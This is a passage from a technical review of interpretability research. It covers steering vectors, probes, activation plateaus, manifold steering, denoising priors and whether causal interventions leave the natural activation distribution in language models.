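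### Do good probes make good steering vectors?

In the AXBENCH tests, Wu and colleagues found that logistic-regression probes and differences in means were almost equally good at detection, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. Both scored low as steering vectors, but the differences in means did more than twice as well as the probes, with 0.239 out of 2 against 0.098. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 in detection, so much of that task didn't require access to the network's activations. One method trained a single direction for both jobs and scored 0.938 in detection and 0.543 in steering, which shows that the two aims are compatible.

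Sadeghi and Becker compared families of directions w_λ, from strongly adjusted probes to the difference in means, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They tested truthfulness on question-answer pairs and sentiment on Yelp reviews. A larger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, directions at or near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. A simple calculation also predicted where steering would work best in all six, counting only the part of each push that lies along the difference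 in means.

The difference in means wasn't always the best steering vector, though. For sentiment, directions between the two ends steered 27% to 56% more strongly. Most of this advantage disappeared when the probes and the steering used the same text, although some remained in Qwen. Under those matched conditions, a good truthfulness probe in Gemma steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference in means, mainly because the difference in means had become much weaker. All these directions were computed from a formula, and probes trained by an optimiser could behave differently.

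A difference in means can also fail because there is no consistent difference to average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering worked best when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed the same way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes another failure, in which a nonlinear probe can find the concept but the direction separating the two groups has little effect on the output tokens. Similarly, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that SAE features that detect inputs well rarely have a clear effect on outputs.

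### Information the network may not use

High probe accuracy shows that the information is decodable on inputs like those tested. The information may not be decodable on very different inputs, such as ones an attacker has designed, and the network may not use it.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the next layer reads only x₂. The probe (1, −1) still recovers s perfectly, but s has no effect on anything the network does next.

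Steering with the probe's weights is not a reliable test either. If the next layer reads x₁ + x₂, which equals s + 2n, its result depends on s. But adding (1, −1) leaves that sum unchanged, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the signal. If the layer reads only x₁, adding (1, −1) changes the result, even though the layer never computes the difference x₁ − x₂ that the probe uses.

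## What happens to a network when an intervention moves it away from natural activations?

A weak steering vector usually has little visible effect. A stronger one moves the output towards the intended behaviour, and a very strong one makes the text repetitive or meaningless. *Steerable by Design* (2026) measured this with difference-in-means vectors in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, but reduced a combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. At strength 4, the combined score was down to 0.04, while the concept score had kept rising. The language model used to grade the answers still detected words related to the concept in text that no longer made sense.

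### Why the effect grows and then collapses

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive much of this pattern from a simplified language model that has one vector for each context and a single output layer. In that model, steering with a difference in means multiplies the probability of each token z by

exp(αM(z))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that have the concept, minus its average in contexts that lack it.

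Suppose a neutral token has a probability of 90% and M = 0, "sad" has 9% and M = 1, and "despair" has 1% and M = 2. At α = 2, "sad" rises to 32%. At α = 6, it falls to 2% and "despair" reaches 98%. The combined probability of the two sad words rises along an S-shaped curve, from 10% to 57% to almost 100%, so a measure of sadness would show steady success even as almost all the probability moved to "despair".

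Prediction loss on ordinary text rises immediately, roughly with the square of α, so doubling a small α makes the increase in loss about four times as large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this pattern in eleven real language models. They also prove that the output stops depending on the prompt when αv is much longer than everything else in the activation. This happens because a transformer rescales its activation before the output layer, so only the direction of v matters. At α = 200, vectors for "evil" made tokens such as "horrifying" and "murderous" the most likely next words. The real models sometimes departed from the S-shaped curve, for example when punctuation became the most likely token.

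Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found the same S-shape when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as a narcissist and asked it yes-or-no questions. They model the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as

aα + b + cNᵏ

where N is the number of example answers in the prompt, k is less than 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Raising the log-odds by 2 takes the probability from 2% to 12% if they start at −4, but from 27% to 73% if they start at −1. A small increase in strength can therefore change behaviour abruptly without the activation crossing any boundary. The formula predicted held-out results very well, with a correlation of 0.98, but only over a limited range. For some personas the range was −3 to 3, and for others it was −1.5 to 1.5. Bigelow and colleagues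 suggest that larger pushes take the activation to a region where the linear relationship no longer applies.

The number of steered tokens matters as well as α. In Gemma 2 2B, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that repetition and perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) rose as the intervention covered more token positions. Low perplexity doesn't rule out a collapse, though. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes some models that broke down into strings such as "contentment contentment", which are so predictable that their perplexity is low. Others became incoherent, and Qwen2.5 produced stray Chinese tokens and perplexities above 2,400.

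### Activation plateaus

The S-shaped curve explains part of the weak response to small pushes, but real activations also seem unusually resistant to disturbance. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. When they started from a real activation, the output hardly changed until they had rotated it by about 40°. When they started from synthetic activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the output began to change at once.

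The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. The synthetic activations would have a Fréchet distance of almost zero from the real ones, but the network responds very differently to the two groups.

Plateaus develop during training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one prompt's activation into another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models. When the prompts were unrelated, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed sharply, and then stayed close to that of the second. In untrained networks, the output changed almost steadily. The transition became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

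In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more. When they held the MLP outputs fixed at their average over the path between two prompts, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference.

### Error correction and sensitive directions

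Superposition may explain the plateaus. In the earlier example of interference, a feature with strength 5 registered as 0.5 along another feature's direction. If the network computes with many such features, these small errors could build up from layer to layer. A layer that ignored any value below 1 would remove the error and still detect the real feature. It would also ignore most random pushes, since a random push of length 5 in 768 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.18 along any one feature direction. It would still respond to a push of length 5 along the feature's direction.

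This explanation predicts that networks should be more sensitive to feature directions than to random ones. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushes towards a synthetic one, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But moving from activation A towards activation B means adding B − A, which removes part of A as well as adding part of B. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced B − A with the difference between two unrelated activations, and the advantage of real activations over synthetic ones almost disappeared. Compared with this improved baseline, SAE atoms had a larger or smaller effect depending on the SAE. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

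Newer, preliminary tests used differences in means as directions from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of Qwen3 1.7B. These directions changed later layers at much smaller angles than random directions did, while SAE atoms mostly behaved like random directions. In Qwen3, the Mandarin direction worked best at about 20°, where roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

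High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a network treats a direction as a separate feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compare individual directions with mixtures of two. Suppose the network starts to respond when a push along either of two perpendicular directions reaches length 1. If only the total length matters, an equal mixture will also work at length 1. If the network has a separate threshold for each direction, the mixture has to reach length 1.41, because only 0.71 of its length lies along each one. They describe the cases in between with

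|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions, each measured relative to its own threshold. Total length alone corresponds to p = 2, and fully separate thresholds correspond to an infinite p. With p = 2, a network can have no more specially sensitive directions than it has dimensions, which is too few for superposition.

Their main experiments rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping their length fixed, and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. The mean exponent was 2.42 for differences in means between concepts and 2.28 for frequently active SAE atoms. Directions that an optimiser chose for their large downstream effect averaged 2.21. Principal components, random directions and differences between unrelated activations averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for concepts also held in five other models. SAE atoms can have a high exponent despite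 the preliminary results, because the exponent is calculated after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each direction.

These controls could each count as "on the distribution," because differences between unrelated activations are natural differences and leading principal components are high-variance directions. The network doesn't respond specially to either in this test, so being a natural difference or having high variance doesn't make a direction a feature.

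The effect is also fairly small. At the median exponent of 2.30 for concept directions, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% longer than a push along one direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think imperfect directions might explain this. They ran the same test on a two-layer network designed to remove noise, in which 1,024 neurons handle 4 to 16 times as many known features. The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and the exponents fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from the features. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, they were 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. But this network has an unusual nonlinearity and its features are only on or off, so its exponents can't be used to estimate how accurate the directions in language models are.

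### Are these experiments themselves off-distribution?

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a typical activation might have 100 active features out of 20,000. A random push slightly changes thousands of features at once, which ordinary text may never do. Moving between two real activations has a similar problem, because the midpoint between two activations with different sets of 100 features has about 200 active at half strength. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their plateau results might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

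Concept directions reduce this problem but don't remove it, since adding a Mandarin direction to an English sentence can still combine features that rarely occur together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that later layers might return activations to a surface where natural activations lie after any small deviation, without treating individual features specially. They think this would be broadly consistent with their results.

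The experiments are good evidence that trained networks resist small artificial disturbances, and that this resistance varies with direction. They are much weaker evidence that networks correct the interference that arises on ordinary text, because that interference comes from whichever features are active at the time, and none of these experiments isolates it.

### Can side effects be predicted?

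Even a modest intervention can have unwanted effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured two problems. The first was inconsistency, where the same feature changed the output in different ways in different contexts. The second was collateral change, measured as the number of other SAE features that changed in a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

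Duan then tried to predict both from information available before steering, such as how close an atom is to other atoms and how strongly it affects the output tokens directly. The predictions were used to choose features that should steer cleanly and features that shouldn't, which Duan compared on new text:

| Model | Consistency: predicted clean / messy | Collateral change: predicted clean / messy |
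|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Consistency is the average cosine between an atom's effect in one context and its average effect, ignoring sign. The predictions improved both consistency and collateral change in GPT-2, only consistency in Pythia, and only collateral change in Gemma and Llama. The other differences were not statistically significant. The most useful predictor also varied between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

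The low consistency in Gemma and Llama makes it hard to give an atom a single causal meaning. Even the effects of atoms predicted to be clean pointed in quite different directions from one context to the next. The consistency values can't be compared directly across models, because Duan used different SAEs and steered at different depths.

### Wrong direction, excessive size or unnatural combination

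Steering can fail because the direction is wrong. In that case, increasing the strength may make the text break down before the behaviour appears. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, found no clear effect of steering in Phi-4-mini, and suggest that their vectors may have missed the concept or that the model may not represent it linearly. Neither reducing the strength nor returning the steered state to the distribution can fix a wrong direction.

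If the only problem is that the push is too large, the same vector should work at a lower strength. If different prompts start to produce the same output, the push may be too large, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result predicts this for very large α.

A network can respond abnormally to a state whose parts are each ordinary but don't normally occur together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE to find the active atoms in real activations, then replaced each atom with another that is active about equally often, keeping the weights. The resulting activations had even less of a plateau than random synthetic ones. Choosing replacements that also preserved the angles to the strongest atom helped, but real activations still had the flattest plateaus. SAE reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference.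 So whether a state is natural depends on which atoms occur together, as well as on how many are active and their weights. Lowering α may not solve this, because a weaker intervention can still add a feature that doesn't belong in the context.

Successful steering alone also doesn't show that a direction represents a concept. At very large strengths, the steering vector acts almost directly on the output layer, so any vector that resembles the output vectors for sad words will produce sad words, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent sadness. At lower strengths, the vector may act through a pathway that is inactive on natural activations. A high exponent isn't enough evidence either. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents, their preliminary results included many that didn't otherwise behave like features.

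## Does steering work better when it follows natural activations?

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If natural activations lie along a curve, a long enough push will move the activation off it, which could explain some of the failures of ordinary steering. Some researchers therefore move the activation along a curve fitted to natural activations. Others push it straight and then pull the result back towards the activation distribution. Both methods often produce better text or more orderly answers, but that alone doesn't show that staying close to natural activations is the reason.

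*Curveball Steering* compares straight and curved steering on artificial surfaces, with curvature settings from 0.1 to 20. Curved steering did better when the curvature was high. Above a setting of about 8, straight steering pushed points off the surface and its performance collapsed.

### Moving along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method manifold steering. For the weekdays, it uses the curve described earlier, a cubic spline that passes exactly through the average activation for each day in a space of 64 principal components. The averages come from 49 questions, one for each combination of starting day and step of one to seven days, with activations recorded at the last token in layer 28 of 32. To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers chose 50 points along the curve and ran the model once for each, overwriting the 64 components with that point and leaving the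 rest of the activation unchanged. For comparison, they used 50 points on the straight line between the Monday and Thursday averages.

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved in order from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the line, the probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any weekday.

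A simplified output layer shows how unrelated tokens can get most of the probability. The days lie on a circle of radius 1, and each day's score is 10 times the dot product of its position with the activation. All other tokens together have a fixed score of 4, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle, those two days score 9.0 each and the other tokens get 0.3% of the probability. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is in the same direction but only 0.22 from the centre. There, the two days score 2.0 each and the other tokens get 74%. The example doesn't explain the jumps, because Tuesday and Wednesday are still the most likely days at the midpoint.

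To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities on the same questions, without any intervention. The distance from a steered output p to a point q on this behaviour curve is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two match. A 50–50 split between two days, for example, is 0.11 away from a 90–10 split. They took the distance to the nearest point on the curve and added up the results for all 50 steps. They did the same for questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages:

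| Task | Distance from natural outputs: curve / line | Reverse search, R²: path found / line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The line's totals are 2.6 to 3 times the curve's. But over 50 steps, the line's weekday total averages 0.019 per step, about the distance between a 50–50 split and a 69–31 split. The line's outputs for weekdays are therefore only mildly unnatural on average, though some steps could be much worse. For ages, the line's average is 0.27 per step.

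The method also worked on two-dimensional surfaces. The model processed long random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words until its activations reflected the grid's layout. Moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface then changed the predicted position along one grid axis, with little effect on the other.

### Searching backwards from behaviour

The last column of the table comes from the opposite experiment, which Wurgaft and colleagues call pullback. They picked 20 output distributions along the behaviour curve and used an optimiser, starting from the straight line, to find activations that would produce them. R² measures how closely the resulting path follows the activation curve, with 1 meaning an exact match. In all four tasks, the path was much closer to the activation curve than the straight line was.

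*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, points out that the two geometries "need not align at all". Many different activations could in principle produce the same output, so the search might have ended elsewhere.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

The curve from Monday to Thursday has to pass through the Tuesday and Wednesday averages. Each is an average of activations from questions with that answer, so it is unsurprising that steering to these points makes the model say Tuesday and Wednesday. The naturalness score then compares the steered outputs with outputs from the same set of questions. The straight line is not built from the intermediate averages, so it is at a disadvantage on a test that rewards producing the days in order. Someone who only wants the model to answer Thursday can use the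 endpoint and ignore the path.

The reverse search could change only the first 32 of the 64 principal components, the directions in which natural activations vary most on the task. It therefore couldn't move far in directions where natural activations vary little. The R² calculation also counts only movement within the subspace that holds 99% of the activation curve's variation, so a path could leave the curve in another direction without lowering its score.

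For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalised activations of unusual length, to keep the optimiser out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for this penalty suggests that some unnaturally long activations can produce natural outputs too. The weekday search had no such penalty and still moved from the line towards the curve, which is evidence for the connection. It shows that natural outputs are available near the curve, though not that they are available only there.

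Manifold steering changed only 64 components of the activation and kept the rest from the prompt, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two average activations. Some of straight-line steering's unnatural outputs could therefore come from losing information about the prompt rather than from ignoring curvature.

Layer 28 is also close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer, but an activation with so few layers left would likely resemble the output it leads to.

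The circularity is more serious in their test on a video model of a car in a valley. They computed "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position of the car, so steering along a curve through those averages is bound to look natural by that measure. The video frames are better evidence. When the researchers decoded the steered activations into images, steering along the straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while steering along the curve produced a car moving smoothly uphill.

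All these tasks have a known, simple geometry, and in the language tasks the answer is a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a comparable shape, or how to find that shape without first knowing the order of the answers.

### Steering a belief about numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of an unwanted side effect. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so they could read its "belief" about the mean and spread directly from its output. Activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curve.

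Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding half the difference between the averages for 300 and 700 moved the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Moving along a spline through the averages kept the spread close to 100.

Steering along a straight line doesn't necessarily widen the distribution. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal curves with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 gives a normal curve with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a standard deviation of 224. If the model's last-layer activations had encoded the exact log-probabilities linearly, steering along a straight line would have shifted the mean without widening the distribution. The widening therefore reflects how this model stores the distribution.

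Steering with a single probe direction, the difference between the probes for means of 700 and 300, also took the output away from the intended family. Sarfati and colleagues did better by interpolating smoothly between probes for nine means, but this kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

Another of their experiments shows that the model also produces wide distributions without steering, as it moves from one belief to another after an abrupt change in its input. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to recover. The wide outputs of linear steering are still off target for someone who wants a standard deviation of 100, but whether the activations behind them are off-distribution depends on whether the reference inputs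 include sequences with such a switch.

### Learning the geometry from outputs

Manifold steering needs labelled answers and a decision about whether they form a loop or an open line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* avoids both by learning what should count as a short path. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small step, and the length can depend on where the step starts and which way it goes. Under the ordinary metric, the shortest path is a straight line. Under the metric used here, the squared length of a small step Δ is

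‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²

where J describes how the square roots of the output probabilities respond to a small change in the activation, and ε is a small constant. A step is long if it changes the output a lot. A step that leaves the output unchanged costs almost nothing, even if it leads to a region with no natural activations. So the metric itself favours smooth changes in behaviour and has no direct preference for natural states.

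Calculating J at every point is expensive, so the method trains a small network, called an encoder, to map activations to new coordinates. Distances in these coordinates should match distances between the model's output distributions over a fixed list of answers, such as the seven weekdays. An optimiser then finds a short path. The experiments used the same four tasks with an instruction-tuned version of the model:

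| Task | Distance from natural outputs: learned path / spline / line | Final probability of target: learned path / spline and line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 / 0.101 / 0.101 | 0.202 / 0.049 |
| Months | 0.046 / 0.115 / 0.112 | 0.467 / 0.128 |
| Letters | 0.035 / 0.023 / 0.026 | 0.074 / 0.060 |
| Ages | 0.531 / 0.208 / 0.188 | 0.785 / 0.138 |

The learned path always gave the target answer the highest probability, but its outputs were more natural only for weekdays and months. For letters and ages, they were the least natural of the three.

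The spline and the line did almost equally well in these experiments, where the comparison was fair because both changed only the 64 principal components. But neither steered the weekdays properly, since a weekday was the most likely token at fewer than 5% of the points on either path. A method that barely changes the model's output can still get a good naturalness score because the output stays close to where it started, so the similar results are weak evidence about whether following the curve helps.

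The learned path had a different advantage, because it replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation. When the researchers restricted their encoders to the 64 components, none of the 22 versions they tried could steer the model, whether they had learned distances between activations or between outputs. The researchers did not test a straight line that also replaces all 4,096 coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the full activation for their straight line, but not for their curve. So neither comparison between the winning method and the straight line isolates the effect of the path's shape.

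### Pushing first and correcting afterwards

The Generative Latent Prior of Luo and colleagues needs no labels and no particular shape. It is the diffusion model of activations described earlier. During training, it sees mixtures of a natural activation z₀ and random noise ε,

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

and learns to undo the mixing in small steps. To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal amount of noise, so that t = 0.5, and let the model remove the noise in 20 steps. The hope is that the noise hides unnatural details while leaving the intended concept visible, and that the model then fills in realistic details.

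The prior imitates the activation distribution fairly well. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, activations that the largest prior generated from pure noise had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones. SAE reconstructions had a distance of 1.99, even though they started from real activations. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the distances were 5.93 for the prior and 6.91 for the SAE. Two samples of real activations also differ, by 0.22 in the small model and 2.60 in the large one. After subtracting these baselines, the prior's distance was 82% smaller than the SAE's in the small model but only 23% smaller in the large one.

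Replacing real activations in the eight-billion-parameter model with the prior's reconstructions, which come from the same noising and denoising, raised its prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. So on ordinary text, the procedure keeps most of the information the model needs for its predictions.

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on SAE atoms, on difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, and on steering vectors for personas such as "evil". In each case, a language model or another automatic measure scored how strongly the text showed the concept and how fluent it was. Ordinary steering strengthens the concept but makes the text less fluent. With the correction, the concept was stronger at the same fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, which is when ordinary steering does the most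 damage. Priors trained with more compute also gave better results.

### Does denoising keep the intervention?

A simple case shows what the correction can remove. Suppose natural activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and look at one principal direction with variance λ, measured on the scale where the added noise has variance 1. A perfect denoiser starting at t = 0.5 then turns a steered value x into

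√(λ/(λ + 1)) · (x + ε)

If λ is 100, a push of 4 keeps an average size of 3.98. It shrinks to 2.83 if λ is 1 and to 0.40 if λ is 0.01. The denoiser keeps nearly all of a push along directions in which activations vary a lot, and removes most of a push along directions in which they hardly vary. This is useful if the removed part of the steering vector only causes side effects. But if that part is what changes the behaviour, the denoiser removes the intervention itself. Real activations aren't normally distributed and the trained prior isn't perfect, so these numbers are only a guide.

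The sample outputs fit the idea that denoising undoes part of the steering. To match the fluency of ordinary steering, Luo and colleagues used a higher strength with denoising, 3.0 instead of 2.0 for the "evil" persona and 1.6 instead of 1.2 for positive sentiment. But weaker steering can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the strength would only move the results along the original trade-off, and denoising produced a better one.

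The denoiser must also fill in what the noise has hidden, without access to the original activation. In one sentiment example, ordinary steering completed a sentence about government plans with a long string of zeros, while the corrected version described a new 1,000 km railway line. The corrected text is much more fluent but hardly more positive. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving the prior the unsteered activation could reduce the loss of information.

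A better test would measure how much of the original steering vector remains after denoising, and whether the remaining change affects later layers as it did before denoising. Higher concept and fluency scores can't show this, because the corrected activation could produce the concept in a different way. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the correction to ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and also aims to keep the intended shift, so the question applies beyond text models.

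### Better control without a naturalness requirement

A method can steer very well without any explicit requirement to stay near natural activations. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network that reads a description of a concept and changes the activation in several small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, t, c)

Here, c is the concept, N is the number of steps, T sets the strength, t is the current position between 0 and T, and v is the learned change. Training rewards the model for predicting example answers that show the concept, and encourages different concepts to produce different changes. Nothing in the training refers to the activation distribution.

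Most earlier methods that edit activations did worse than prompting in the AXBENCH tests. The strongest, HyperSteer, narrowly beat prompting on concepts from its training but did worse than prompting on new ones. Jin and colleagues' method beat prompting on both. On new concepts, it scored 1.015 out of 2 in the smaller Gemma 2 model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 in the larger model, compared with 1.091. The score combines how strongly the answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions.

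Jin and colleagues found that the learned paths were curved. Early steps went in a direction that many concepts shared, and later steps turned towards the particular concept. Using one step instead of three reduced the smaller model's score from 1.015 to 0.837. The changes also differed between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.294. Jin and colleagues suggest that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activation space may be incomplete.

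But a curved path in this method is different from a curve of natural activations. The language model's later layers receive only the final activation on the path. The bends reflect how the added network calculates a change, and the benefit of several steps could come from the extra computation. The final activations may still be fairly natural, since training on fluent answers could favour such states, but the benchmark scores don't measure this.

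Steering scores are what matter for controlling a model, so a fitted curve, a denoiser and an unconstrained network are all reasonable tools. Explaining the model requires evidence about what it does without intervention. If the weekday curve describes how Llama represents uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday, then a question that produces that uncertainty should also produce an activation on the arc between the two days. The results for ambiguous prompts in *Spokes, not a Ring*, discussed earlier, give some reason to doubt that it does.

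## Can a causal test be run without leaving the activation distribution?

Keeping a steered activation close to natural ones can improve the text a network produces, but it can also prevent a causal test from showing which of two variables matters. To find out, a researcher has to change one variable and hold the other fixed. If the two always change together on natural inputs, this creates a state that no natural input produces.

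### Two variables that always agree

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. x₁ is 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is English, and x₂ is 1 if the text contains accented letters and 0 if it doesn't. In the reference inputs, every French text has accents and no English text does, so the only natural activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A later layer uses the activation to decide whether to reply in French, and its score y could follow any of these rules:

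y = x₁, y = x₂, or y = (x₁ + x₂)/2

All three rules give 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so we can't tell them apart with any amount of natural data. Setting the activation to (1, 0) distinguishes them, because they then give 1, 0 and ½. The difference would matter for an English menu full of dish names with accents, which would get a French reply under y = x₂ but not under y = x₁.

The menu also weakens this argument, because it is a real input that produces (0, 1), and adding such menus to the reference inputs would make the test natural. Properties of text are rarely perfectly correlated, and if one text in 100 breaks the pattern, 10,000 texts contain about 100 informative cases. The argument is strongest when no input can separate the variables. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights always have the same value. Only intervening or inspecting the weights can show which of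 them affects the next layer, and inspection becomes very hard when the effect passes through dozens of nonlinear layers.

### Why swapping coordinates creates new states

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will usually produce unnatural ones sooner or later. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two points on its edge,

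c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r)

and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 1.41r, so the new point is well outside the disc. The proof needs only one such pair, and most swaps are less extreme. If the natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten lands outside it.

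A set of activations is closed under swapping if exchanging any coordinates between any two members always gives another member. Grant and colleagues show that this happens only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take individually. Each value in such a combination occurs in some member, so one can start with a member that has the right first coordinate and copy in the other coordinates one at a time from members that have them. If every swap stays in the set, the final combination must be in it too. A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, is closed under swapping only if it is a box aligned with the axes.

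Sets with gaps can also qualify. In the AND network described earlier, the rotated coordinates take every combination of 0 and 1, so the rotated swap gave a natural activation. Rotation doesn't help with the disc, because the disc has the same shape in any rotated coordinates.

So swaps are guaranteed to produce natural activations only if the variables already occur in every combination. In the French example, natural activations would then have been enough to distinguish the rules. Researchers most need the intervention when some combinations are missing, and in those cases a swap may produce an unnatural activation.

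### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues also measured how far the states produced by three methods diverge from natural ones in language models. They used Earth Mover's Distance, with the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. For difference-in-means patching, they took 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama 3 8B Instruct and averaged over all layers. For SAEs, they took 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model. For DAS, they took 1,000 swapped activations from an earlier experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model. The distances for all three methods exceeded the baseline, although difference-in-means patching and DAS can have high behavioural accuracy. They treat this as evidence that divergence is common, and leave open whether it undermines any particular claim.

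*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports much smaller departures for steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. But 95% of pairs of natural activations at a given position already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. Cosine similarity is therefore a weak test here, because a large shared component can hide an unusual change in everything else. The paper's better argument is that the departures were about equally large at every token position, while the effect on the model's stated confidence was specific to one position, which general disruption would not explain.

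*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, automatically checks for divergence by flagging patched activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a typical point has a distance of about 28, so a cutoff of 2 would flag practically everything unless it were scaled for the number of dimensions.

### Borrowing values from real runs

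One compromise is to use only activations that the network produces on real inputs, but to combine them in ways that no single input would. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the network checks only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The algorithm makes all these swaps together, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

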